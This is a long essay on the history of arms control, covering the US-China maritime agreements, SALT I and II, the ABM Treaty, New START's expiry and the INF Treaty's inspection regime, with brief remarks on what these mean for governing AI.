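The American and Chinese militaries have copied much of the Cold War arrangement, with less success. On 19 January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for private annual meetings that alternate between the two countries. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title to avoid suggesting that China was a Cold War enemy. The agreement lacked the detailed rules and signals of the 1972 agreement.

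On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after they made an emergency landing. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two of them tried to snag its towed listening equipment and then stopped in front of the ship, which had to brake hard to avoid a collision.

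The missing rules came in 2014. In April the navies of 21 Pacific countries, meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao, reaffirmed a code for unplanned encounters that included a set of signals. In November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming weapons, and the following year they added rules for aircraft. By then the two countries had most of what the Americans and Soviets had agreed in 1972, and their rules for aircraft went further. But dangerous encounters continued. In 2023, for example, a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber.

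The main obstacle is that the United States and China disagree about where American forces may operate. Countries may claim an exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and gives them rights over fish, oil and other resources. The United States holds that foreign militaries may still carry out surveillance there, while China regards American surveillance in its zone as illegal and threatening. A similar dispute led to the Black Sea collisions of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union resolved it within two years by adopting the same reading of the law, which the United States and China have not done.

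China also had less to gain from making surveillance safe. In 2012 Redden and Saunders found that China could not watch American forces the way American forces watched China, so it lost little by making surveillance dangerous. They describe Chinese harassment as a deliberate attempt to raise the risks until the Americans stayed away. A government that uses the danger of a collision as a threat has no reason to want fewer close calls. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but added that "we care about national security more".

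Redden and Saunders thought the balance might shift over the next 10 to 15 years as China acquired a larger navy and more interests overseas. China has since built that navy, including aircraft carriers, but so far has not become noticeably more tolerant of American surveillance near its coast. This may mean that equal capability matters less than they thought, or that Chinese leaders still do not expect a collision to lead to war.

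Another difference, Pedrozo notes, is that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind. The same gap could weaken AI incident rules that applied only to armed forces, since private companies build and run many of the systems. The two militaries also publish accusations and video of each other's behaviour, and Winkler doubts that any Chinese admiral would now admit to bad flying.

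Chinese leaders have also repeatedly suspended the talks, usually in protest at American actions over Taiwan. Winkler connects this to the level at which the arrangements with China were signed. Only the defence ministries signed them, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments. He recommends an agreement between governments, which might protect the meetings but would do less about the encounters. Admiral Samuel Paparo, an American commander in the Pacific, believes that Chinese crews have been following orders from above to be more aggressive, which would mean that the leader Winkler wants to sign the agreement is also responsible for the crews' behaviour.

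Pedrozo opposed any such agreement with China, partly because of concerns about relative gains. He wrote in 2012 that it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige by treating it as the equal of the American and Soviet fleets, and might win it a larger share of China's defence budget. The US Navy had faced much the same prospect with the Soviets in 1972 and had still signed. Pedrozo also thought existing maritime rules were enough, and Redden and Saunders agreed that the rules at sea were not the problem.

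The best evidence for this is how the same two navies behave in other waters. When American and Chinese ships worked against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, their encounters were professional and cooperative, and Marine Link reports that a Chinese frigate joined an American warship in practising the code for unplanned encounters. Chinese crews can clearly follow the rules, and they break them mostly near China's coast, where their government wants the Americans to leave.

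## SALT: limiting unequal forces

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two agreements that made up SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, on 26 May 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed a day earlier, had not required either navy to give up any ships, but the SALT I agreements restricted what each country could build.

The negotiators had to compare two different forces, and each government wanted to limit whatever the other had more of. The Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, and some of them were much larger than any American one. The United States had more long-range bombers, a lead in putting several warheads on one missile, and bases and allies close to Soviet territory.

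### Why the two sides limited defences

Missile defences can lead a rival to build more missiles, because they weaken its threat to retaliate. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one side builds 200 interceptors that never miss. If its rival fires all its missiles first, 800 warheads still get through. But if the side with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 850 of its rival's missiles, only 150 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors can stop them all.

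The rival will want to restore its ability to retaliate. To get 150 warheads past the interceptors, it needs 350 missiles to survive, and if only 15 per cent survive an attack, it must own about 2,300. In this example, the rival responds to 200 interceptors by building about 1,300 missiles. Real interceptors would have missed often, but a cautious planner had to allow for the chance that the other side's interceptors would work.

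The two governments adopted this reasoning in the treaty's preamble, where they called limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the preamble, with an official American commentary, in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

Under the treaty, each side could defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a wider defence. Each area could hold no more than 100 interceptors. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one area each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, within months of finishing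 it.

The negotiators also tried to stop either side from preparing a larger defence that it could complete quickly. Factories can make interceptors fairly quickly, but a large radar takes years to build, so the negotiators limited radars as well. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because one further inland could help to guide interceptors. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and it banned upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to hit long-range missiles.

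Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, read the treaty as forbidding everything it did not expressly permit, including defences based on new physical principles. Reagan's officials rejected this reading in 1985, arguing that the treaty let them develop and test such defences in space. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in 1972, disagreed.

The ABM Treaty was also half of a trade. According to Cameron, the Soviets wanted to limit America's technologically advanced missile defences, while the Americans wanted to halt the Soviet missile build-up. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to address both. Smith tried to keep the two issues linked, telling the Soviet delegation on 9 May 1972 that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such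 agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

### Who was ahead in 1972?

The text of the Interim Agreement, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published as *SALT I*, contains no figure for land-based missiles. The two sides instead promised not to start building fixed launchers for them after 1 July 1972, but could finish those already under construction. This left them with unequal totals, which the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers, though Cameron puts the American figure at 1,056.

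The negotiators did set numbers for submarines in a protocol. The United States started from 656 launchers and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines. The Soviet Union started from 740 and could go up to 950, on no more than 62. For each submarine launcher it added above its starting figure, either side had to retire an older launcher on land or on an older submarine. If the Americans retired 54 land-based missiles and the Soviets retired 210, both could reach their submarine ceilings without changing their overall totals.

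| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Missile warheads after 1977, if each Soviet launcher held only one | about 3,200 | 2,358 |

The Soviet Union therefore led by 648 launchers, or 38 per cent. In the last row, the United States leads instead. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 separately targeted warheads after the agreement expired in 1977. If every Soviet missile still carried one warhead, the United States would lead by 842, or 36 per cent. Its lead would be even larger if the count included American missiles with a single warhead.

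It also leaves out bombers, which the Interim Agreement did not cover. The United States had roughly three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union, and each could carry several weapons.

The two sides found it harder to agree on whether to count American forces in Europe. Soviet negotiators argued that any American weapon able to hit Soviet territory was strategic, including aircraft based in Europe or on carriers. The Americans replied that these forces were there to defend allies, and that the Soviet Union had its own shorter-range missiles pointed at those allies. The two sides settled on a definition that suited the American position. A land-based missile counted as intercontinental only if it could fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern United States and the north-western Soviet Union. An American missile in West Germany could therefore reach Soviet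 cities and still not count.

Moscow tried to make up for some of this with submarines. On 17 May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, stated that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to match them. He added that the submarine ceilings only partly made up for the Soviet disadvantage, and he wanted later talks to close American submarine bases abroad. Those bases let American submarines start their patrols closer to their target areas and spend less time travelling. Smith rejected the statement on 24 May and again on the day of the signing.

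The two sides signed the same ceilings but explained them differently. Soviet officials could treat their extra launchers as compensation for Western submarines and bases, while American officials told Congress that US warheads and bombers offset the Soviet lead in launchers. This helped the two governments sign in 1972, but it left them without an agreed definition of equality for the next treaty.

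The freeze also suited the Americans better than it might seem from the totals. Only the Soviet Union was building new launchers quickly, so stopping construction mainly held back the Soviets. Meanwhile, the Nixon administration kept working on weapons the agreement allowed, including a new land-based missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, insisted on such improvements. Some historians argue that the administration used SALT to steer the competition towards technology, where the United States was strong.

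### How satellites counted missiles

The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors into its bases. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in a 2021 paper for CSBA, an American defence research organisation, that the two sides got around this by relying on national technical means, such as satellites. In both 1972 agreements, they promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A government could therefore break the agreements by blinding a satellite or covering a new silo, even if it built nothing the agreements prohibited.

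The ban on concealment made an exception for existing construction methods, so a shipyard that already fitted out submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The Americans were uneasy about this, and six days before the signing they stressed to the Soviets that the United States considered the ban important at the places where submarines were berthed or fitted out.

Silos were easy to monitor by satellite because they are large, do not move and take many months to build. Analysts could photograph the same site every few weeks and see the work begin. Submarines can hide at sea, but not while they are being built in a few large shipyards. When one emerged, analysts could count the missile hatches along its deck. Launchers were therefore easier to count than missiles, which is one reason the negotiators limited launchers. A government could have hidden hundreds of spare missiles in warehouses,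 but it would have had trouble firing them without launchers.

According to the official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States wanted to ban mobile launchers, which carried missiles on trucks or trains, because they were so hard to verify. The Soviets refused. To finish the agreement, the Americans dropped the proposal and announced that they would consider such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but this statement did not bind Moscow.

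Satellite photographs could still mislead, so the two governments took doubtful cases to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in December 1972. Its members could ask for explanations, volunteer information and agree on how to dismantle old launchers, but they could not punish anyone. In 1973, for example, the Americans noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. The Soviets said they were for launch control, and the Americans eventually accepted this after watching the construction. The Soviets complained about shelters that American crews put over silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

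The commission's work went less smoothly than the official American commentary suggests. According to that commentary, the commission settled every concern that the United States raised there. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the ABM Treaty.

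In the Krasnoyarsk case, satellites found a violation years before it became useful, but the commission could not end a violation that Moscow chose to deny. The United States could safely wait because one misplaced radar would not have protected the Soviet Union from retaliation. The political damage was greater, and Edelman thinks Moscow had to resolve compliance disputes like this one before the two sides could reach the later agreements.

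### The failure to limit multiple warheads

Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under each missile's nose cone. In April 1970 each side proposed a ban on multiple warheads that would have favoured itself. The Americans, who had been testing them since 1968, proposed to ban tests and deployment, with inspectors to check compliance. This would have left the Soviets with designs they could never test. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. This would have let them catch up technically, and the Americans could not have seen inside Soviet factories to check that production had stopped.

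Neither side worked hard to reach a compromise. The United States put its first missiles with separately targeted warheads into service in June 1970, and the Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973.

American officials had justified these warheads partly by the need to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty then removed most of that need, but the Americans already had the warheads and were relying on them to offset the Soviet lead in launchers. Giving them up would have made the unequal ceilings much harder to defend in Congress.

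The American advantage did not last. In the calculation above, the Soviet Union was 842 warheads behind, a gap it could have closed by putting three warheads instead of one on each of 421 missiles. Soviet missiles were also often bigger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the SS-18.

Multiple warheads also made land-based missiles a more tempting target. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos, to be reasonably sure of destroying them, would have taken 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union had fewer land-based missiles than that, so it could not have launched such an attack with one warhead on each missile, but with ten on each it would have needed only 211 missiles. The attack would still have been extremely rash, because American submarines and bombers could have retaliated, but the possibility of it became a powerful argument against further agreements.

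Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of multiple warheads in 1969 and 1970. Thomas Schelling criticized arms control more broadly in a 1985 article that Cameron discusses. He thought it had gone wrong after 1972 because the two governments argued over numbers of weapons and neglected the qualities that made a first strike more feasible, such as accuracy and the number of warheads available for each target.

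Better negotiators probably could not have got a ban in 1970. A ban on tests would have been fairly easy to check, because radars can follow the warheads as they separate, but it would have preserved an American lead. The best time for it was probably before 1968, when neither side had begun testing, but the talks did not start until November 1969.

### The demand for equal numbers

Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had conceded too much. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Because the amendment covered only intercontinental forces, it left out American aircraft in Europe and the British and French submarines, so the Soviets could regard Jackson's version of equality as an American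 advantage.

Jackson's supporters soon had another grievance. The Interim Agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets had refused to define "heavy". The Americans announced their own definition on the day of the signing and said they assumed the Soviets would take it into account. The Soviets later replaced many of their light missiles with the considerably larger SS-19. This broke no agreed rule, but many Americans felt cheated.

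In November 1974 President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev in Vladivostok, and they agreed on equal limits. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers in total, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. To reach this agreement, Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for American forces in Europe, and Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its heaviest missiles.

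Negotiators needed more than four years to turn this formula into a treaty, partly because they disagreed about which weapons to count. One dispute was over a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire, which might have been able to reach the United States. The Soviets said it was not an intercontinental weapon, and the Americans eventually settled for a separate assurance that no more than 30 would be built a year.

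President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The ceiling would start at 2,400 and drop to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The two governments also exchanged official figures for their own forces, which the Soviets had not provided in 1972.

| Declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 |
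| Long-range bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union had removed 220 land-based launchers since 1972 and added 210 on submarines, much as the Interim Agreement required. Counting bombers as well cut its lead over the United States from 638 to 221. To reach the limit of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers, while the United States would have given up 33, some of them bombers already in storage.

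The negotiators dealt with hidden warheads by adopting counting rules. If a government had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Because the Americans could not reliably tell the silos apart in two missile fields in Ukraine, the Soviets agreed to count all the launchers there this way, although some held a different missile.

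SALT II set the equal totals Jackson had asked for, but he still opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Soviet Union could keep 308 launchers for heavy missiles while the United States could have none. With ten warheads each, these missiles alone could have carried 3,080 warheads, more than enough to aim two at every American silo. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. Both governments said they would still observe the main limits, but Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

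Parity was therefore not enough to save SALT II. The treaty's supporters had won equality in launchers, but its opponents were now comparing warheads and missile size. The treaty might have narrowly passed if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan, but equal launcher totals could not settle the dispute over what to count.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

By the late 1990s, some American officials wanted a missile defence against countries other than Russia. Edelman points to North Korea's test of a longer-range missile in August 1998, which raised fears that a small hostile state might be able to strike the United States. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia did not agree. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, as Atomic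 Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

Supporters of the treaty had warned that missile defences would lead to more offensive weapons. At first this looked wrong, because in May 2002, while the United States was withdrawing from the treaty, Bush and Putin agreed to cut deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Edelman sees this agreement as evidence that much goodwill remained between the two governments.

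The day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, however, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had not yet entered into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, a ban negotiators had failed to achieve in 1970. In 2018 Putin presented several unusual new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defence. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but designs meant to evade interceptors fit quite well with the reasoning of 1972, that missile defences lead the other side to build more offensive weapons.

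### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 set equal limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its negotiators still had to choose how to count warheads, and they agreed to count each bomber as one, however many it could carry. Either side could therefore stay within the limit and have more than 1,550 weapons available.

Putin offered in 2025 to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The United States had not answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later, according to DW (2026), President Donald Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated", said it was "being grossly violated" and asked for a new one. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that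 neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this as the first time in more than half a century that the two largest arsenals had no caps, which is true only if caps include promises that were not legally binding. No treaty limiting both countries' long-range offensive forces was in force between October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. For much of that time the two governments kept to the old limits voluntarily, which is roughly what Putin offered to do in 2025.

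### Three countries and one ceiling

Trump also wanted China in any new agreement. He met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but they set no date and did not mention limits.

Russian officials soon lowered expectations. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the next day that there were no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work but that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, as Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports.

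Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but far too weak in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He notes that the five recognised nuclear powers made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held their own talks since 2010 without concrete results. In December 2026 he found that the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

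Unequal forces are harder to limit among three countries than between two. Kommersant's *Три в уме* cites estimates of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. A freeze like the one in 1972 would lock China into a much smaller arsenal, while equal ceilings near the American or Russian level would invite it to build several times as many weapons as it has. The United States might also object to equal ceilings, because its two rivals could together have twice its force. Russia wants to include Britain and France, which have about 225 and 290 warheads, but they refuse for much the same reason as China.

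The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests one way around this, drawing on the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis. He thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every launcher it has, so the United States, Russia and China could all promise to stay below that number without China giving up anything it plans to build. The proposal includes no formal system for checking the promise, so it would be easy to doubt. A more modest option is for all three to notify one another before missile launches. China already does this with Russia, and it voluntarily notified the United States of tests in 2024 and 2026, though it still resists a formal agreement.

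## The INF Treaty and the price of inspection

SALT I limited launchers that satellites could count. In the later 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile that satellites could easily lose track of because it could move at night. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres was just short of the intercontinental range that SALT covered, so it could hit Western Europe and most of Asia but no part of the United States except Alaska. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, while the missiles it replaced had carried one.

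In 1979 NATO decided that the United States should try to negotiate limits on these missiles while preparing to put 572 of its own in Western Europe from December 1983. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 464 would be cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles, which are much faster. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II could reach Moscow quickly, leaving them little time to tell an attack from a false alarm.

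### From the zero offer to the treaty

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and older SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow would have had to destroy existing missiles in return for Washington cancelling ones it had not yet deployed. Soviet negotiators proposed instead that each side keep up to 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. They also opposed any new American missiles in Europe. On 23 November 1983, as the first of those missiles were arriving, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

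Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. Over the next two and a half years he dropped most of the Soviet conditions.

| Issue | Earlier Soviet position | What Moscow accepted by December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| British and French forces | Count them with the American ones | Leave them out |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | Freeze them | Destroy them |
| Shorter-range missiles | Freeze them | Destroy them |
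| Other arms talks | Link this treaty to limits on long-range missiles and space defences | Sign it separately |
| Inspection | Refuse the American proposals | Admit inspectors to bases and destruction sites, and to the gates of one factory |

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give those up too, along with all shorter-range missiles.

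Moscow had complained about the British and French forces since SALT I. As late as autumn 1985, it was proposing that its SS-20 warheads equal in number the American, British and French ones combined. The Americans insisted on a treaty between two countries only. Moscow could probably give way safely because its long-range missiles could still hit Britain and France.

A similar dispute arose over 72 West German Pershing IA missiles, whose warheads belonged to the United States. Washington refused to include another country's missiles in the treaty. In August 1987 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, said he would dismantle them if the superpowers scrapped theirs. His pledge gave Moscow what it wanted while keeping the treaty bilateral.

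Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, quote Reagan's remark that, unlike earlier treaties, this one "didn't simply codify the status quo". He also recited a Russian proverb, "trust but verify". The World's *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask ‘What next?’* (2019) records Gorbachev's reply: "You repeat that at every meeting."

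### Why the Soviet Union destroyed more

Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives final totals of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. The two governments' declared figures for November 1987 differ slightly from these totals, but they show where the gap between the two sides came from.

| Missiles declared in November 1987 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
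| Intermediate-range, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range, not deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Shorter-range, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range, not deployed | 170 | 539 |
| Total | 859 | 1,752 |

The two sides had deployed almost the same number of intermediate-range missiles. Most of the gap in missiles destroyed came from shorter-range missiles, of which the United States had none deployed. The gap in warheads was wider. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, which could carry a total of 1,962 warheads. If each of the remaining missiles on both sides carried one warhead, the Soviet missiles could carry 3,154 in total and the American missiles 846. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both sides could reuse the warheads on weapons that the treaty did not cover.

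Geography partly explains why Moscow accepted this. The treaty removed American missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet Union, while the Soviet missiles it removed had mainly threatened American allies. The Soviet Union also had long-range missiles that could hit many of the same European targets, so it lost less military power than the totals suggest.

American deployment probably helped too, because it gave Washington missiles to trade. But the first missiles arrived in 1983, and Moscow did not accept the zero option until 1987. The change of Soviet leader seems to have mattered at least as much. This fits Jane Vaynman's argument that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make agreements between adversaries possible. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises her book on arms control.

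### Why zero was easier to check

A limit of zero spared the two governments the argument over what to count that had damaged SALT II. It also made violations easier to prove, because one clear photograph of a missile would be enough. Under a ceiling of 100, the Americans would have had to show that at least 101 missiles existed at the same time, while some of them were being driven around at night. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten missiles, and American intelligence had a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year, the chance of spotting at least one would have been about 40 per cent in the first year and almost 80 per cent over three years.

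The treaty also banned production and flight tests, and it required both sides to close the missile bases. A government that hid missiles would therefore have struggled to train its crews or check whether the ageing missiles still worked.

The rules for the transition show how much more complicated a ceiling is than a ban, which requires no total once all the missiles are gone. For part of the three years allowed for destruction, each side could keep a limited number of missiles, so the negotiators had to decide what counted as one. If a side stored a ballistic missile in pieces, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. For some types, a launch canister counted as a missile unless its owner could prove that it was empty.

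Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country which is good at nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero nuclear weapons than under a limit of 100, because a few secret bombs would change the balance far more if the limit were zero. This is a strong objection to relying on a simple ban when a country has no other nuclear weapons. It matters less for the INF Treaty, since both superpowers kept thousands of warheads on other weapons and ten hidden SS-20s would have added little.

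### From the missile lists to the factory gates

The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years before 1987, with little success. In *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history of the American inspection agency, Harahan contrasts the treaty with a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe. The 35 countries in that agreement carried out five inspections in 1987, while the INF Treaty allowed the superpowers more than 340 in its first full year.

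The two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with coordinates and site diagrams. The Soviet Union listed nine SS-20s at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and the United States listed 101 cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England. They updated these figures through the risk reduction centres when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months afterwards. Each side could compare the other's list with its own satellite images, so a government that left out a base risked being caught even before inspectors arrived.

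Inspectors then had 60 days, from 1 July 1988, to check the lists in person. American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five countries of Western Europe. Escorts from the inspected side met each team and stayed with it throughout.

The treaty gave each side 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles and three years to eliminate its intermediate-range ones. In the first six months, each side could eliminate up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them. Crews destroyed nearly all the others at agreed sites while inspectors from the other side watched. In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, and the American and Soviet team leaders signed the report together. Inspectors could also visit closed bases to confirm that the missiles and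 equipment were gone.

The treaty also gave each side the right to make short-notice visits to check whether missiles had returned. It allowed 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could visit only the current and former missile sites on the lists, so they had no right to look inside a suspicious warehouse somewhere else.

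Satellites covered some of the places that inspectors could not enter. For up to three years, either side could ask up to six times a year for the other to open the roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The other side had six hours to open the roofs and bring the missiles into view, and had to leave everything in place until 12 hours after the request. This made it harder to hide SS-20s among missiles that the treaty allowed.

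The hardest place to monitor was a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk. The factory had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked the same as the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors could live in Votkinsk and watch the factory gates day and night. Soviet inspectors had the same right at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

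The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had different second stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could tell that a missile was not an SS-20 without learning much else about the SS-25. Soviet officials closely guarded this limit on what inspectors could learn, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres too large.

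*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, written by Bohlen, Burns and other participants in the negotiations, ranks these measures among the most intrusive in any arms control agreement. Early estimates were that the United States would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year for them. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the work at Votkinsk led to lasting friendships and marriages.

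### How much inspection is too much?

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring under any arms agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or restart the arms race. A visit that confirms a missile base holds no banned weapons may also show where the guards stand and which other weapons are there.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can clash. Let q be the chance that monitoring catches a violation, which rises as the inspected state gives inspectors more access. Suppose the state would gain 6 by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught. Its average gain from cheating is 6(1 − q) − 4q, so q must be at least 0.6 to deter it.

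The inspecting state can also be tempted to break the agreement. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to it, while breaking the agreement and using what its inspectors have learned is worth 4 + 7.5q, where q is the level of inspection. It will keep the agreement as long as q is no higher than 0.8. Any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore works for both sides.

If inspectors learned more secrets on each visit, breaking the agreement might be worth 4 + 12q. The upper limit on inspection would then fall to 0.5, below the 0.6 needed to deter cheating. No level of inspection would satisfy both limits, so the two states would fail to agree even though both would be better off with a deal.

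The example also suggests three ways to solve the problem. First, if satellites alone can raise q to 0.6, the inspected state does not have to admit anyone. Second, a better instrument can lower the 12 by showing inspectors only what they need to see. Third, secure retaliatory forces can reduce what a state would gain by cheating. If that gain fell from 6 to 4, a q of 0.5 would be enough, which is just within the limit.

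In Coe and Vaynman's own, more complicated model, two states could always reach a deal if inspection gave away no military secrets. However tempting it was to cheat, they could keep adding inspectors. But the model covers only whether a deal would produce gains to share. It assumes that the two sides can agree on how to share them, a problem the SALT negotiators spent years on. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be willing to bargain before verification can become the main obstacle.

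They also cite evidence from outside the Cold War. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq, mostly at his palaces and at the office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he still had banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that he had none.

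A state may also fear that inspectors will discover how poorly armed it is. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspection partly because their stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could see under construction. Aircraft were harder to limit because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors of the computers used for AI would face a similar difficulty.

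### Open Skies, SALT and INF

Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal is close to the case in which no level of inspection works. It would have let each superpower fly over the other's territory. Aircraft that could photograph any part of the Soviet Union to check compliance could also have identified targets for an attack. The Soviet government called the plan spying and refused it.

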